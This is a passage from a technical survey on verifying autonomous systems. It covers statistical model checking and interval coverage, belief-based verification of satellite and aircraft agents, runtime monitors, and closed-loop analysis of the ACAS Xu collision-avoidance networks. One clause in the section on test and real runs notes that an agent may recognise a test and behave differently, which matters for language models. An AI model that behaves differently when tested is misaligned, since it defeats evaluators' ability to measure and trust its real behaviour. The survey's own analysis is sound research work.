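A program can bound the worst-case failure probability from above and below if it stores the model. It counts how often each action leads to each next state and derives an interval for each transition probability. An algorithm then computes the highest and lowest worst-case failure probabilities consistent with these intervals. This covers every scheduler without sampling any, and it works even when the transition probabilities are unknown in advance. But it requires memory for every transition. Meggendorfer and colleagues report that such methods often handle tens of thousands of transitions, far fewer than plain sampling can handle.

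The program must also be able to determine which next states are possible. Without either this information or the smallest probability that any possible step can have, finite data cannot rule out an unseen step, and Kueffner and colleagues note that it is then impossible to give a guarantee that has no time limit.

Earlier work used much of its data to estimate probabilities that could not affect the answer. If a robot circles in part of the warehouse that it can leave whenever it chooses, the exact odds of each turn there do not change its best chance of reaching the desk. Meggendorfer and colleagues identified such steps, merged chains of other steps, and replaced Okamoto's bound with tighter intervals. On nine standard problems, they matched the earlier precision with 2 to 134 times fewer samples. The largest reduction, from 61,140 samples to 455, was for a protocol that assigns network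 addresses. The tighter intervals alone reduced the worst-case number of samples by a factor of only about 1.2 to 1.4, so most of the larger reductions came from using the structure of the model.

### Intervals that miss too often

All these figures assume that a 95% interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time. Statisticians call the actual share the interval's coverage. Statistical model checking uses "sound" in its own sense, to describe a tool whose coverage is always at least the stated confidence level.

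The textbook formula for an interval fails this test, and by a wide margin when failures are rare. It adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N) from the observed fraction p̂. If 100 runs are all safe, p̂ and the square root are both 0, so the interval shrinks to the single value 0, which implies that the system never fails. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data extends to 3.6%.

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of current tools. With a fixed number of runs, five of eight tools estimated probabilities soundly, and three of those five used Okamoto's wasteful bound. When the user specified a margin of error and the tool chose the number of runs, only two of ten were sound, and both used Okamoto's bound.

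Many of the other programs recompute the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This is unreliable because the width depends on the results. With the textbook formula, the interval has width zero if the first runs are all safe, and a program without a minimum number of runs would stop there. Even the Clopper-Pearson interval loses its guarantee under this stopping rule.

Budde and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by repeating the analysis 5,000 times on each of 44 problems from a standard collection. Each problem involves estimating an average cost or reward, and the stated coverage was 95%.

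| Method | Problems with coverage clearly below 95% | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook (normal) interval, 1,000 runs | 10 | 90.8% |
| Student's t interval, 1,000 runs | 9 | 90.2% |
| Stop when the textbook interval is narrow enough | 16 | 72.3% |
| Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, 1,000 runs | 0 | 99.9% |

The unsound methods' average coverage was close to 94% or 95%, so a user would seldom notice anything wrong. The stopping rule was the least reliable, with more than a quarter of its intervals wrong on the worst problem. For estimating probabilities, Budde and colleagues recommend calculating the number of runs in advance from the Clopper-Pearson interval, and they built this into their tool, modes.

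Kueffner and colleagues found the same mistake in programs that estimate every step of a model. These programs collect samples, compute intervals and, if the result is too imprecise, collect more. Each round uses the full 5% allowance for error, so the chance of an error can be up to 10% after two rounds, and with unlimited rounds an error can become certain. The flaw invalidates the correctness proofs of most earlier work on the subject. One earlier method had avoided it by giving each round a smaller share of the allowance, but it needed many extra samples.

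Their solution, the confidence sequence, gives intervals that remain valid however often the program checks them. One version extends the idea behind the sequential test. For every candidate probability q, the program compares how well q explains the data with how well its own running predictions do. Once the predictions have done 20 times better, it rejects q permanently. The true value has at most a 5% chance of ever being rejected, so the program can stop at any time. Together with other improvements, this method needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best tools.

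Similar shortcuts appear in tests of AI agents. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for checking whether a change has made an agent worse, proves its guarantee for the Clopper-Pearson interval but uses the Wilson interval in practice, on the grounds that its coverage is similar. Budde and colleagues list the Wilson interval as unsound. If an agent fails in 0.17% of runs, for example, a 95% Wilson interval from 100 runs contains that value only 84% of the time. When the interval misses in this case, it overestimates the failure rate, which is the cautious direction, but the proof as written does not apply to the Wilson interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the textbook formula when a language model evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points.

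### Neural policies as schedulers

A trained policy can itself make the choices that a model leaves open. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) starts from a model in which the agent's actions are nondeterministic and the environment's responses are random. At each step, the simulator passes the current state to the policy, a neural network, and carries out the action it selects. Only the environment's randomness remains, so an ordinary statistical model checker can estimate how often the policy fails.

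The test case is Racetrack, a simplified driving problem in which a car must reach a goal without hitting a wall. The road is slippery, so trying to accelerate may have no effect. For small tracks, exhaustive model checking can compute the best possible policy, which shows how much of the crash risk comes from the network and how much from the road. The same method can show whether further training helps.

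The simulator treats the network as a black box, so the number of neurons affects only how long each decision takes. But *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the method needs a formal model that a computer can run. An error in the modelled environment, such as too much grip on the road, directly affects the estimate.

Sampling also estimates how often a policy fails, so it can miss rare failures that exact checking can find. For the navigation policies that Amir and colleagues checked, a statistical check would largely have confirmed the high success rates from training. It would have found the faulty decisions only when the simulated robot happened to encounter the sensor readings that cause them.

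In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) applied statistical model checking to a neural driving policy in the MetaDrive simulator. They assembled seven routes from straight roads, curves, intersections and roundabouts, and ran the policy 1,000 times on each. One requirement was that the car must not stay below a certain speed for more than three consecutive steps. The policy met it in 67.5% of runs on a straight road followed by an intersection, and in 43.1% on a straight road, a roundabout and a curve. By Okamoto's bound, 1,000 runs give a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points. Nobody had trained the policy to meet this requirement, so the low figures do not show that it drives badly.

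The experiment was meant to avoid simulating every route from beginning to end. The team also simulated each type of road 1,000 times on its own and combined the results. For the two routes above, the combined estimates were 70.7% and 47.4%, and most others were about as close to the full simulations. One estimate was off by 11.6 percentage points. It concerned whether the car would at some point steer hard for three consecutive steps on a route with its last three sections in random order.

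### Test runs and real runs

Pomalapally and colleagues trace the large error to the states in which the sections begin. On a full route, the car enters a curve at the speed and angle at which it left the previous section, but in the separate simulations it started from speeds and positions the testers had chosen. The team used importance sampling to give more weight to starts that resembled those on the full route, but this works only if the two sets of starts overlap. If the car often leaves a roundabout at an angle that no separate test included, there are no matching runs to reweight.

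The same problem can arise between any simulation and the real world. Every bound in this section assumes that the test runs are independent draws from the same distribution as the runs after deployment. Suppose a robot always crashes when a pallet blocks its aisle, and the simulator puts a pallet there in one run in 10 million. Three million test runs will probably all be safe, and the engineers will correctly conclude that the simulated robot fails less than once in a million runs. If a pallet blocks the aisle once in 1,000 trips in the real warehouse, the real crash rate is 1,000 times that bound. More simulated runs would only tighten the bound for the simulated warehouse. The engineers need records of how often pallets block real aisles, and those records go out of date when the warehouse changes. The assumption also fails if the agent recognises a test and behaves differently in it,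 which matters for language models.

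## Checking the decision-making program and assuming the rest (the 2010s)

One response to the gap between simulated and real environments is to leave most of the environment out of the model, as in a method that Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis, Matt Webster and their colleagues developed in the 2010s. They model check the program that makes a machine's high-level decisions, and treat its sensors and motors as a source of unpredictable messages to that program.

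### Beliefs, goals and plans

The method suits machines in which one program makes the high-level choices and a conventional control system carries them out. On an unmanned aircraft, for example, the program chooses the route and an autopilot works the controls. The program must be a rational agent, which here means it stores explicit reasons for its actions. It has beliefs (its current information, which may be wrong), goals, and plans that specify what to do when certain events occur while it holds certain beliefs. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, point out that these terms are metaphors and do not imply human-like thought.

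The agent's beliefs are much coarser than the sensor data. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes a satellite system in which a separate layer of software turns readings such as "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3" into beliefs such as "a thruster is broken". The agent then has few enough possible inputs for a model checker to try them all.

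The checker, Agent Java PathFinder, runs the agent program itself. Whenever the program reads new information, the checker tries every combination of beliefs that the verifiers have allowed. If the verifiers allow everything the sensors could report, the check over-approximates the environment. In a check of a car's cruise control, for instance, the driver could brake and accelerate at the same time.

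The requirements change too. Let B mean "the agent believes that". Instead of the usual safety property G ¬bad, the verifier checks:

G B ¬bad

This requires only that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening.

### A satellite takes up its position

Dennis and colleagues applied the method to software for satellites that fly in formation. Each satellite has three thrusters, called x, y and z, and each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch lines if one breaks. In the simplest case, one satellite has to move to the middle of a line and stay there. The check went as follows:

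1. The team read the code of the layer between the sensors and the agent, and listed the beliefs it can add. These concern whether the satellite is close to a position, whether a thruster is broken, which fuel line a thruster is using, and whether a route is available.
2. They replaced that layer with a small program that changes these beliefs at random each time the agent acts. The checker explores every possible outcome.
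3. They wrote the requirement as F B *holding the middle position*. This cannot be true of every run, because in some runs the route planner never answers.
4. They therefore added two assumptions. If the agent asks for a route, it eventually believes it has one, and if it follows a route, it eventually believes it has arrived.
5. The checker proved that the requirement holds in every run that satisfies both assumptions.

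The team then allowed thrusters to break.

| Thrusters that may break | Assumptions | What the agent eventually believes | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Planning and travel succeed | It is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| x, y and z | Planning succeeds | It is holding its position, or a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 79 minutes |
| x only | Planning and travel succeed, switching fuel lines cures the fault, and no fault forces the agent to give up | It is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 minutes |

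The team had already tested the software in simulation and on physical satellite models in a laboratory. Model checking still revealed situations for which the agent had no suitable plan, such as a repaired thruster that reports a fault again.

None of these results shows where the satellite actually is. For that, engineers must also prove by other means, such as an analysis of the sensors, that the satellite is in the middle whenever the agent believes it is.

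### The case for checking only decisions

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) state this limit openly in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. Their guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its overall effects". They argue that no one can reasonably claim more without a complete model of the environment, and that decisions are what regulators need to know about.

When regulators certify a conventional aircraft, they usually assume that a properly informed pilot will try to keep it safe. If a program replaces the pilot, verifiers can check that assumption. One of the British Rules of the Air forbids an aircraft to taxi without permission, which becomes:

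G (B *taxiing* → B *taxi clearance given*)

Webster, Cameron and colleagues checked an unmanned aircraft's agent against properties based on the Rules of the Air and on interviews with experts about good flying practice.

Another advantage is that the checker runs the real decision-making program, whereas NASA's group rewrote the Remote Agent's code by hand as a smaller model. The checker found that the aircraft's agent requested the fuel level at three points in a flight but deleted the old figure at only two. The agent could therefore hold two conflicting fuel levels and approve a route without enough fuel. Flight simulations had missed this because the simulated aircraft always carried plenty of fuel.

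Fisher, Dennis and Webster also want to distinguish an agent that knowingly chooses a dangerous action from one that chooses it because its information is wrong. This helps engineers locate a fault, but bystanders face the same danger in both cases. An agent that perceives less can also pass verification more easily. For example, a property might require that an agent which believes another aircraft is on a collision course will eventually take avoiding action. An aircraft that cannot detect others never forms that belief, so it satisfies the property without ever avoiding anything. Fisher and his co-authors therefore treat the accuracy of beliefs as a separate question that needs its own analysis.

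### False beliefs, delays and failed actions

For the cruise control, Dennis and colleagues proved that the car accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance behind the car in front. The car can satisfy this property and still crash in several ways.

The belief may be false. If the radar misses a motorcycle, the agent believes the road is clear and accelerates. The proof assumes that another component calculates "safe" correctly, which is especially hard to guarantee when a neural network interprets camera images.

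The belief may also be out of date. In the satellite checks, the team treated reasoning as instantaneous and let beliefs change only when the agent acted. If verifiers model a car this way, nothing in the model can happen between its judging the gap and choosing to accelerate. On a real road, the driver in front may brake during that time.

Finally, the action may fail. The agent may order the car to brake when the gap becomes too small, but the brakes may be too weak. The satellite proofs assume that such failures do not happen. The first result in the table, for example, assumes that a satellite following a route eventually believes it has arrived.

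Alice, an autonomous Ford, is an example of how a fault can lie between planning and control. It competed in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles organised by the American defence research agency DARPA. According to Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013), a defect that compromised safety stayed hidden during more than 300 miles of test driving and first appeared in the competition, during a left turn. Even if those miles had been a random sample of competition driving, 300 miles without a failure would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that failures occur less than about once every 100 miles.

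In *Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems* (2009), Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues verified the planner and controller together and worked out which planned paths the controller can follow safely. In their model, the controller adjusts the vehicle at roughly regular intervals, and other events, such as sensor updates, can change its target in between. Their analysis replaces the blanket assumption that the vehicle follows its route with a condition on the route that the planner can be required to meet.

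### Restrictions that exclude the dangerous events

Trying every combination of beliefs soon takes too much computation. In the third satellite check, the model became too large once thrusters y and z could also break, so the team let only x break. An agent that repairs x correctly but mishandles a simultaneous failure of x and y would pass that check. When the team moved on to several satellites, they excluded thruster failures altogether to save time, and did not consider corrupted messages or messages from unknown satellites.

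These restrictions matter because faults often involve a combination of events. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe one such fault in the satellite software. Fuel escaping from a broken line can push a satellite off its path, and the agent then has to fix the thruster and plan a route back. If a message ordering the satellite to a different position arrives before the agent has finished, the agent may try to go to two places at once. The team found this bug when an attempted proof failed. Neither the checks in the table nor the later formation checks cover this combination, because the first set leaves out incoming messages and the second leaves out broken thrusters.

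Readers can see an assumption written into the formula, but a restriction on the environment is easier to overlook because the formula is the same whether one thruster can break or three. Dennis and colleagues address this by listing the permitted beliefs beside each result.

Adding physical detail to a model can also remove behaviour from what is checked. Webster, Cameron and colleagues first represented other aircraft by a single yes-or-no alert, and the checker tried both values. This covers every decision that depends on the alert, but it cannot show whether two aircraft stay 500 feet apart, because the model contains no distances. They therefore built a second model with positions, headings and speeds, in which one other aircraft approached head-on at the same altitude. They warn that in such a detailed model an intruder might never trigger the sensor, in which case the checker would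 never examine the agent's response to an alert, which the first model covers.

The second model also overestimated the distance between the aircraft, giving a minimum separation of 1,129 feet when a more detailed flight simulator gave 820 feet for the same manoeuvre. This was mainly because the modelled aircraft changed direction instantly. When the team added the simulator's turning rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the model's separation fell to 929 feet. All three figures exceed the required 500 feet, so the verdict stayed the same. But if the rule had required 900 feet, even the corrected model would have passed a manoeuvre that failed in the simulator.

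### Comparing a model with physical trials

A simulator is a model too, so a stronger test is to compare the formal model with a physical machine. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) does this for BERT 2, a robot that hands a part to a person during furniture assembly. BERT 2 picks up the part and holds it out. It should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the part, has a hand on it and is pulling gently.

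The team built a probabilistic model of both the robot and the person, with 42,960 states. They assumed the person always does the right thing and guessed that each sensor is right 95% of the time. The model checker calculated a success rate of 99.9995%, well above the 95% the team required for a factory.

The other methods gave different results. In a physics simulation, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, mostly because the robot dropped the part, which could not happen in the formal model. The simulation exaggerated this problem, since the real robot dropped the part in only 3 of 100 separate grasping tests. Ten volunteers then each attempted ten handovers with the real robot, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the part twice, failed to detect the person's pull seven times and lost track of the hand's position relative to the part three times.

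The team used these results to correct the formal model step by step.

| Version of the formal model | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|
| Guessed sensor accuracy | 99.9995% |
| Sensor error rates measured in the trials | 99.9995% |
| Each sensor gives only one result per handover | 90.0% |
| The robot drops the part in 2% of attempts | 88.2% |
| The control software crashes in 0.2% of attempts | 88.0% |

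Better sensor figures alone made almost no difference, because the model let the robot keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds, each with a fresh chance of success, so later readings almost always corrected an error. But the measured rates were failures per handover, not per reading. For example, if a volunteer pulled too gently, the robot failed to detect it and the handover failed. The model's biggest error was in its structure, and adjusting the guessed probabilities within a plausible range would not have revealed it.

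The final match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team took most of the model's failure rates from the same trials. They had also adjusted the simulator until its failure rates resembled the measured ones, and it then gave a success rate of 87.8%. With 100 trials, a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the true success rate runs from about 80% to 94%, if the trials were independent. The data therefore support the conclusion that the robot misses the 95% requirement, but they cannot confirm a model to within a tenth of a percentage point. New trials with different people would be a better test.

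The comparison also revealed a fault that the physical trials had missed. In one of 500 later simulations, the control software crashed because its motion planner did not respond in time. If this happens equally often on the real robot, a set of 100 trials would have about an 82% chance of showing no crash.

Another requirement was that the robot hand over the part whenever the person is ready. The robot passed all 446 tests of this requirement in simulation but failed 10 of 98 in the physical trials. The simulation counted the person as ready when the sensors indicated it, while observers in the physical trials watched what the person did. The simulated tests therefore checked how the robot responded to its sensor readings, much as a proof about an agent's beliefs does, and left out the sensor errors that caused the failures in the physical trials.

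The formal model could not represent some requirements because it contained no speeds or distances, which would have made it larger and harder to check. For example, the robot was required to start at restricted speed, but it violated this requirement in 20 of 98 physical trials.

### Monitoring the assumptions during operation

Engineers cannot test every assumption in advance, but they can have a program, called a runtime monitor, check them while the machine is running. For the satellite, a monitor could time each journey and raise an alarm if the satellite has not arrived by a deadline. The deadline is necessary because "eventually arrives" is a liveness property.

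Angelo Ferrando, working with Dennis, Fisher and others, proposed in 2018 to use one description of the environment for both model checking and runtime monitoring. The model checker uses it to generate the agent's possible inputs, and the monitor uses it to recognise inputs that the check did not cover. If the description allows only thruster x to break, a report that y is broken triggers an alarm, but the agent's response to that failure remains unverified.

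ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published in 2016, does something similar for models that combine decisions with continuous motion. Researchers use such models to prove that moving robots avoid obstacles, as in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016). ModelPlex turns the verified model into conditions that a monitor checks against successive measurements of the real system. If the model allows the change between two measurements, the proof still applies. Otherwise the monitor switches to a fallback action, such as braking. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the same combination of proof and monitoring to Autoware, software for self-driving vehicles.

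A monitor can check only what it can measure, so one that uses the agent's radar will miss any motorcycle that the radar misses. Webster, Western and colleagues used the robot's own sensors to monitor its speed and distance from people, but they recommend independent sensors for real use. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends runtime checks to systems whose full state cannot be observed.

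Detection can also come too late. Suppose one car is following another, both at 30 metres per second. The verified model assumes that both can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and that the car behind starts braking half a second after the car in front. Their braking distances are then equal, so the car behind needs a gap of only 15 metres, the distance it covers before it reacts, and it keeps a gap of 16.

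If the rear car's brakes have overheated and work only half as well, it needs 165 metres to stop, including the half-second delay. The car in front needs 75, so the gap should have been 90 metres. A monitor that compares the rear car's actual deceleration with the model can detect the fault as soon as the car brakes hard. Even if the monitor raises the alarm immediately, the cars collide about 2.8 seconds after the front car starts to brake.

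At that point the monitor can still reduce the harm, for instance by steering into an empty lane or tightening the seat belts. To prevent the collision, it would have to detect the problem before the car needs its full braking power. A temperature sensor on the brakes might give enough warning for the car to fall back to 90 metres. Alternatively, the engineers could assume weak brakes from the start and have the car always keep the larger gap, though fewer cars would then fit on the road. If the brakes fail without warning, only a safety margin already in place can help.

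## Verifying the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks (2017 to 2026)

Two aircraft flying towards each other can close more than 2,000 feet in a second, so they have even less time than two cars to recover from a bad decision. If a neural network makes the decision, verifiers have to inspect thousands of numerical weights instead of beliefs or plans. The networks they have studied most come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

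ACAS Xu is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which another aircraft (the intruder) comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship). It issues an advisory to the ownship every second, either "clear of conflict", which requires no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

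### A table compressed into 45 networks

The designers first stored the system's decisions in a table that describes each encounter by seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation (τ), and the previous advisory. The table scores all five advisories at each of 120 million points on a grid covering the combinations of these quantities. The system looks up the point nearest to the current encounter and issues the advisory with the best score.

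The designers had thinned out the table by a factor of 180, but it still took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. The network took up only 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the space, but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. They therefore divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each decision uses only one network, so this version was slightly faster than the table.

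The networks only approximate the table, and the single large network ranked a different advisory first at about 2% of the grid points. In 10 million simulated encounters, there were 1.47 near-collisions per 10,000 with the table and 1.85 with the first set of 45 networks. One reason for the higher rate was an abrupt jump in the table's scores, which a network approximates poorly because its output changes continuously. After Julian and colleagues adjusted the training to address this and another problem, the rate fell to 1.45, about the same as the table's. They suggest using formal methods to cover the states that simulation misses.

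### Two ways to check a network

The prototype networks that verifiers usually check have five inputs, 300 hidden nodes in six layers, and five output scores. Each hidden node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero otherwise. A property is defined by a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and the verifier checks whether any of those inputs leads to an unsafe output.

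A tiny example network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden nodes, and the output max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

An exact method treats the network as a set of equations and searches for an input that violates the property. In the two-node example, if x is positive, only the first node is active and the output is x. If x is negative, only the second is active and the output is −x. Neither output can exceed 1, so the property holds. Each case has only linear equations, which are easy to solve, but 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

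Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, avoid trying most of these combinations. Their solver works as follows:

1. It starts with values that satisfy the linear equations between the layers, but lets some values lie outside their permitted ranges and some nodes break the rule about negative sums.
2. It repairs these violations one at a time by adjusting other values.
3. If a node needs repair five times, the solver splits the problem into a case where the node is active and a case where it is inactive.
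4. It uses each split to narrow the possible values of other nodes, which often settles whether they are active.

As in bounded model checking, values that satisfy all the rules are a counterexample, and the property holds if none exist. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the nodes often settled the rest. Reluplex solved eight simple test questions in at most 93 seconds each, while two general-purpose solvers solved none of them within four hours. But the problem is NP-complete, so some questions can still take far too long.

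Bound propagation calculates a range for each node from the ranges of the nodes before it. In the tiny network, each hidden node lies between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that the output lies between 0 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, but the calculation has lost the fact that the two nodes are never active together. The calculated range is an over-approximation, which leaves three possibilities:

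- If it contains no unsafe outputs, the property is proved.
- If it contains both safe and unsafe outputs, nothing is decided.
- If it contains only unsafe outputs, every input in the set violates the property.

The range from 0 to 2 overlaps with outputs above 1.5, which the network never produces, and with outputs above 0.5, which it does, so the overlap alone doesn't show whether the network can exceed a limit. A common remedy is to split the inputs. The calculated output range is 0 to 1 both for x from −1 to 0 and for x from 0 to 1, which proves the limit of 1.5. In the worst case, the number of splits also grows exponentially, as Marzari and colleagues point out. Rounding errors can make the results of either method unreliable.

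### A proved property that cannot prevent a collision

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One property is that "clear of conflict" never gets the best score when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. They proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours of computation.

The exact definition covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, ownship speeds of at least 980 feet per second and intruder speeds of at least 960. At those speeds, the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds. Even a strong turn would move the ownship less than 15 feet sideways in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, a near-collision will happen whatever the network advises.

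The property also allows a network to alternate between left and right turns, which would take the ownship almost straight ahead. Checks of single decisions like this one are called open-loop. They can reveal mistakes, and Katz and colleagues found an input for which a network disagreed with the table. But proving many such properties does not establish that the aircraft avoid each other, because none of them describes how the aircraft move or how one decision affects the next. Proving avoidance requires a closed-loop check, which follows the network and the aircraft together over time.

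### Working backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove closed-loop safety for the full range of speeds and directions. They assumed conditions that favour the system: the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the ownship follows every advisory immediately, and the sensors are perfect. Each encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. The aircraft either stay at the same altitude, so τ is always 0, or converge in altitude as τ counts down to 0.

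Bak and Tran round the state of the two aircraft and calculate the networks' inputs from the rounded values, instead of analysing the networks' equations. They first rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. Each network then has a finite number of possible combinations of input values, so a program can run it on every one. This works for networks of any size or type, as long as they have few input variables.

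The search starts from near-collisions and works backwards. Only the relative position of the aircraft matters, so Bak and Tran place the intruder at a fixed point, flying east. They then divide all possible near-collisions into groups, using 4 squares for the ownship's position, 11 ranges for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for the ownship's heading, 5 previous advisories and the 2 altitude settings:

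4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200

For each group, the program does the following:

1. It takes the advisory that the ownship has just followed, such as a strong right turn, and calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
2. It runs the networks on all the rounded states in that earlier region and keeps those in which a network would indeed have advised a strong right turn.
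3. It repeats this from the remaining states, going back one second at a time.
4. If no states remain, the rounded system cannot reach this group of collisions. If the program reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a path from outside the system's range to a collision.

A path found this way may exist only because of the rounding, so the program simulates the encounter again from the same starting point, using the original networks and no rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, the program halves one of the rounding steps and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this procedure ends either with a collision in the original system or with a proof that the rounded system is safe.

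Finding a counterexample usually took less than a minute, and the first ones found also led to collisions in the original system. The table shows four collisions that the paper describes in detail, all of which occurred with the original networks.

| Encounter | Ownship speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) | Altitudes | Separation at the collision (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
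| Turn at the edge of the range comes too late | 140 | 1,113 | Same | 309 |
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | Same | 254 |
| Fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | Converging | 499 |
| Slower intruder, 159 seconds | 111 | 390 | Same | 471 |

### The tail chase and the 159-second encounter

In the tail chase, the intruder approaches from behind at almost ten times the ownship's speed. The ownship is already flying away from the intruder's path. Based on the starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed more than 4,200 feet apart if the ownship had flown straight. But when the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the network advises a weak right turn. It keeps advising right turns for most of the next minute, until the ownship is back in the intruder's path.

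The system therefore causes a collision that would not have happened without it. Safety evaluations often compare the total number of near-collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well by that measure and still create new collisions in particular situations.

For the first 55 seconds of the 159-second encounter, the network advises "clear of conflict". It then advises a weak left turn for 86 seconds. By then the intruder is almost directly behind the ownship. The intruder's direction, which the network receives as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, passes from −179.3 degrees to 179.4. The true change is only 1.3 degrees, but the input jumps from one end of its range to the other. At that moment the advice switches to a strong right turn, and 16 seconds later the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other.

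Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause of the collision. The published positions support the view that the switch was decisive, since they imply that continuing the weak left turn would have kept the aircraft about 700 feet apart. Retraining the network on the same inputs might not remove the problem, because −180 and 180 degrees would still be at opposite ends of the input range. A better encoding replaces the angle with its sine and cosine, which have the same values at both ends. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues propose this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) for a simplified version of the system, where they also suspect that the jump causes errors.

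### A narrow proof and 300 million simulations

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for a fast ownship. They reduced the rounding steps to 250 feet for positions and 50 feet per second for speeds. The program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved that the rounded system is safe for ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The rounded system was unsafe from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and finer rounding led to the third collision in the table, at an ownship speed of 964 feet per second.

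The proven range has little practical use because almost all of it lies above the ground speed limit for these systems. According to Christensen and colleagues, current standards set that limit at 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second.

Bak and Tran compared their search with random testing by simulating 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each altitude setting. They drew starting positions and speeds evenly from the full range and left out sensor noise. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average. With converging altitudes the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. An engineer who ran only one of the collision-free batches could have correctly concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than two in a million such encounters end in a collision.

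The simulations also missed the more extreme speeds, as the next table shows in feet per second.

| Collisions found | 150 million simulations per setting | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 928 | 390 |
| Fastest ownship, same altitude | 452 | 882 |
| Fastest ownship, converging altitudes | 343 | 964 |

The backward search shows that the danger extends beyond slow aircraft meeting very fast ones, although the simulated collisions suggest otherwise. Neither method measures how often dangerous encounters occur in real air traffic, because real speeds and directions are not spread evenly over the full range.

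### What the search itself leaves out

These collisions are stronger evidence against the networks than those in the earlier simulations, which sensor noise might have caused, because here the sensors are perfect and the ownship does exactly what the networks advise. The same assumptions weaken the proof, which does not cover an intruder that turns, a delayed response or a wrong sensor reading. Any of these might cause a collision even at the speeds that the proof covers.

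Bak and Tran also check for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in about 0.4 seconds and be outside it at both checks. Checking only at clock ticks misses warehouse robots that swap cells between ticks for the same reason. The search may still catch many of these encounters, because it covers every starting position and a slightly different start can make the closest approach coincide with a check, but the proof does not guarantee this. Bak and Tran note that established methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging its starting sets of states.

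The most serious limitation, which Bak and Tran acknowledge, is that the proof covers only the rounded system. Rounding can change an advisory, so each system may have runs that the other lacks. One solution would be to install the rounding step on the aircraft, so that the proof applies to the software that flies. They suggest that this could be attractive for certification, although performance would usually be slightly worse.

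Over-approximation avoids this problem but requires much more computation. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer used it to prove that a simplified system with smaller networks was safe at one fixed speed for each aircraft. Bak and Tran report that this took 227 processor-hours. With their method, they proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe at the same speeds in about a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors.

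Bak and Tran's results all concern an early prototype, as they note in their paper's title. The results do not show that the current ACAS Xu has the same faults.

### Single decisions that guarantee lasting safety

Many closed-loop tools follow a system for only a fixed number of seconds. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) prove safety without a time limit and without rounding the networks' inputs. They do this by checking individual decisions against a condition derived from a proof about the vehicles' motion.

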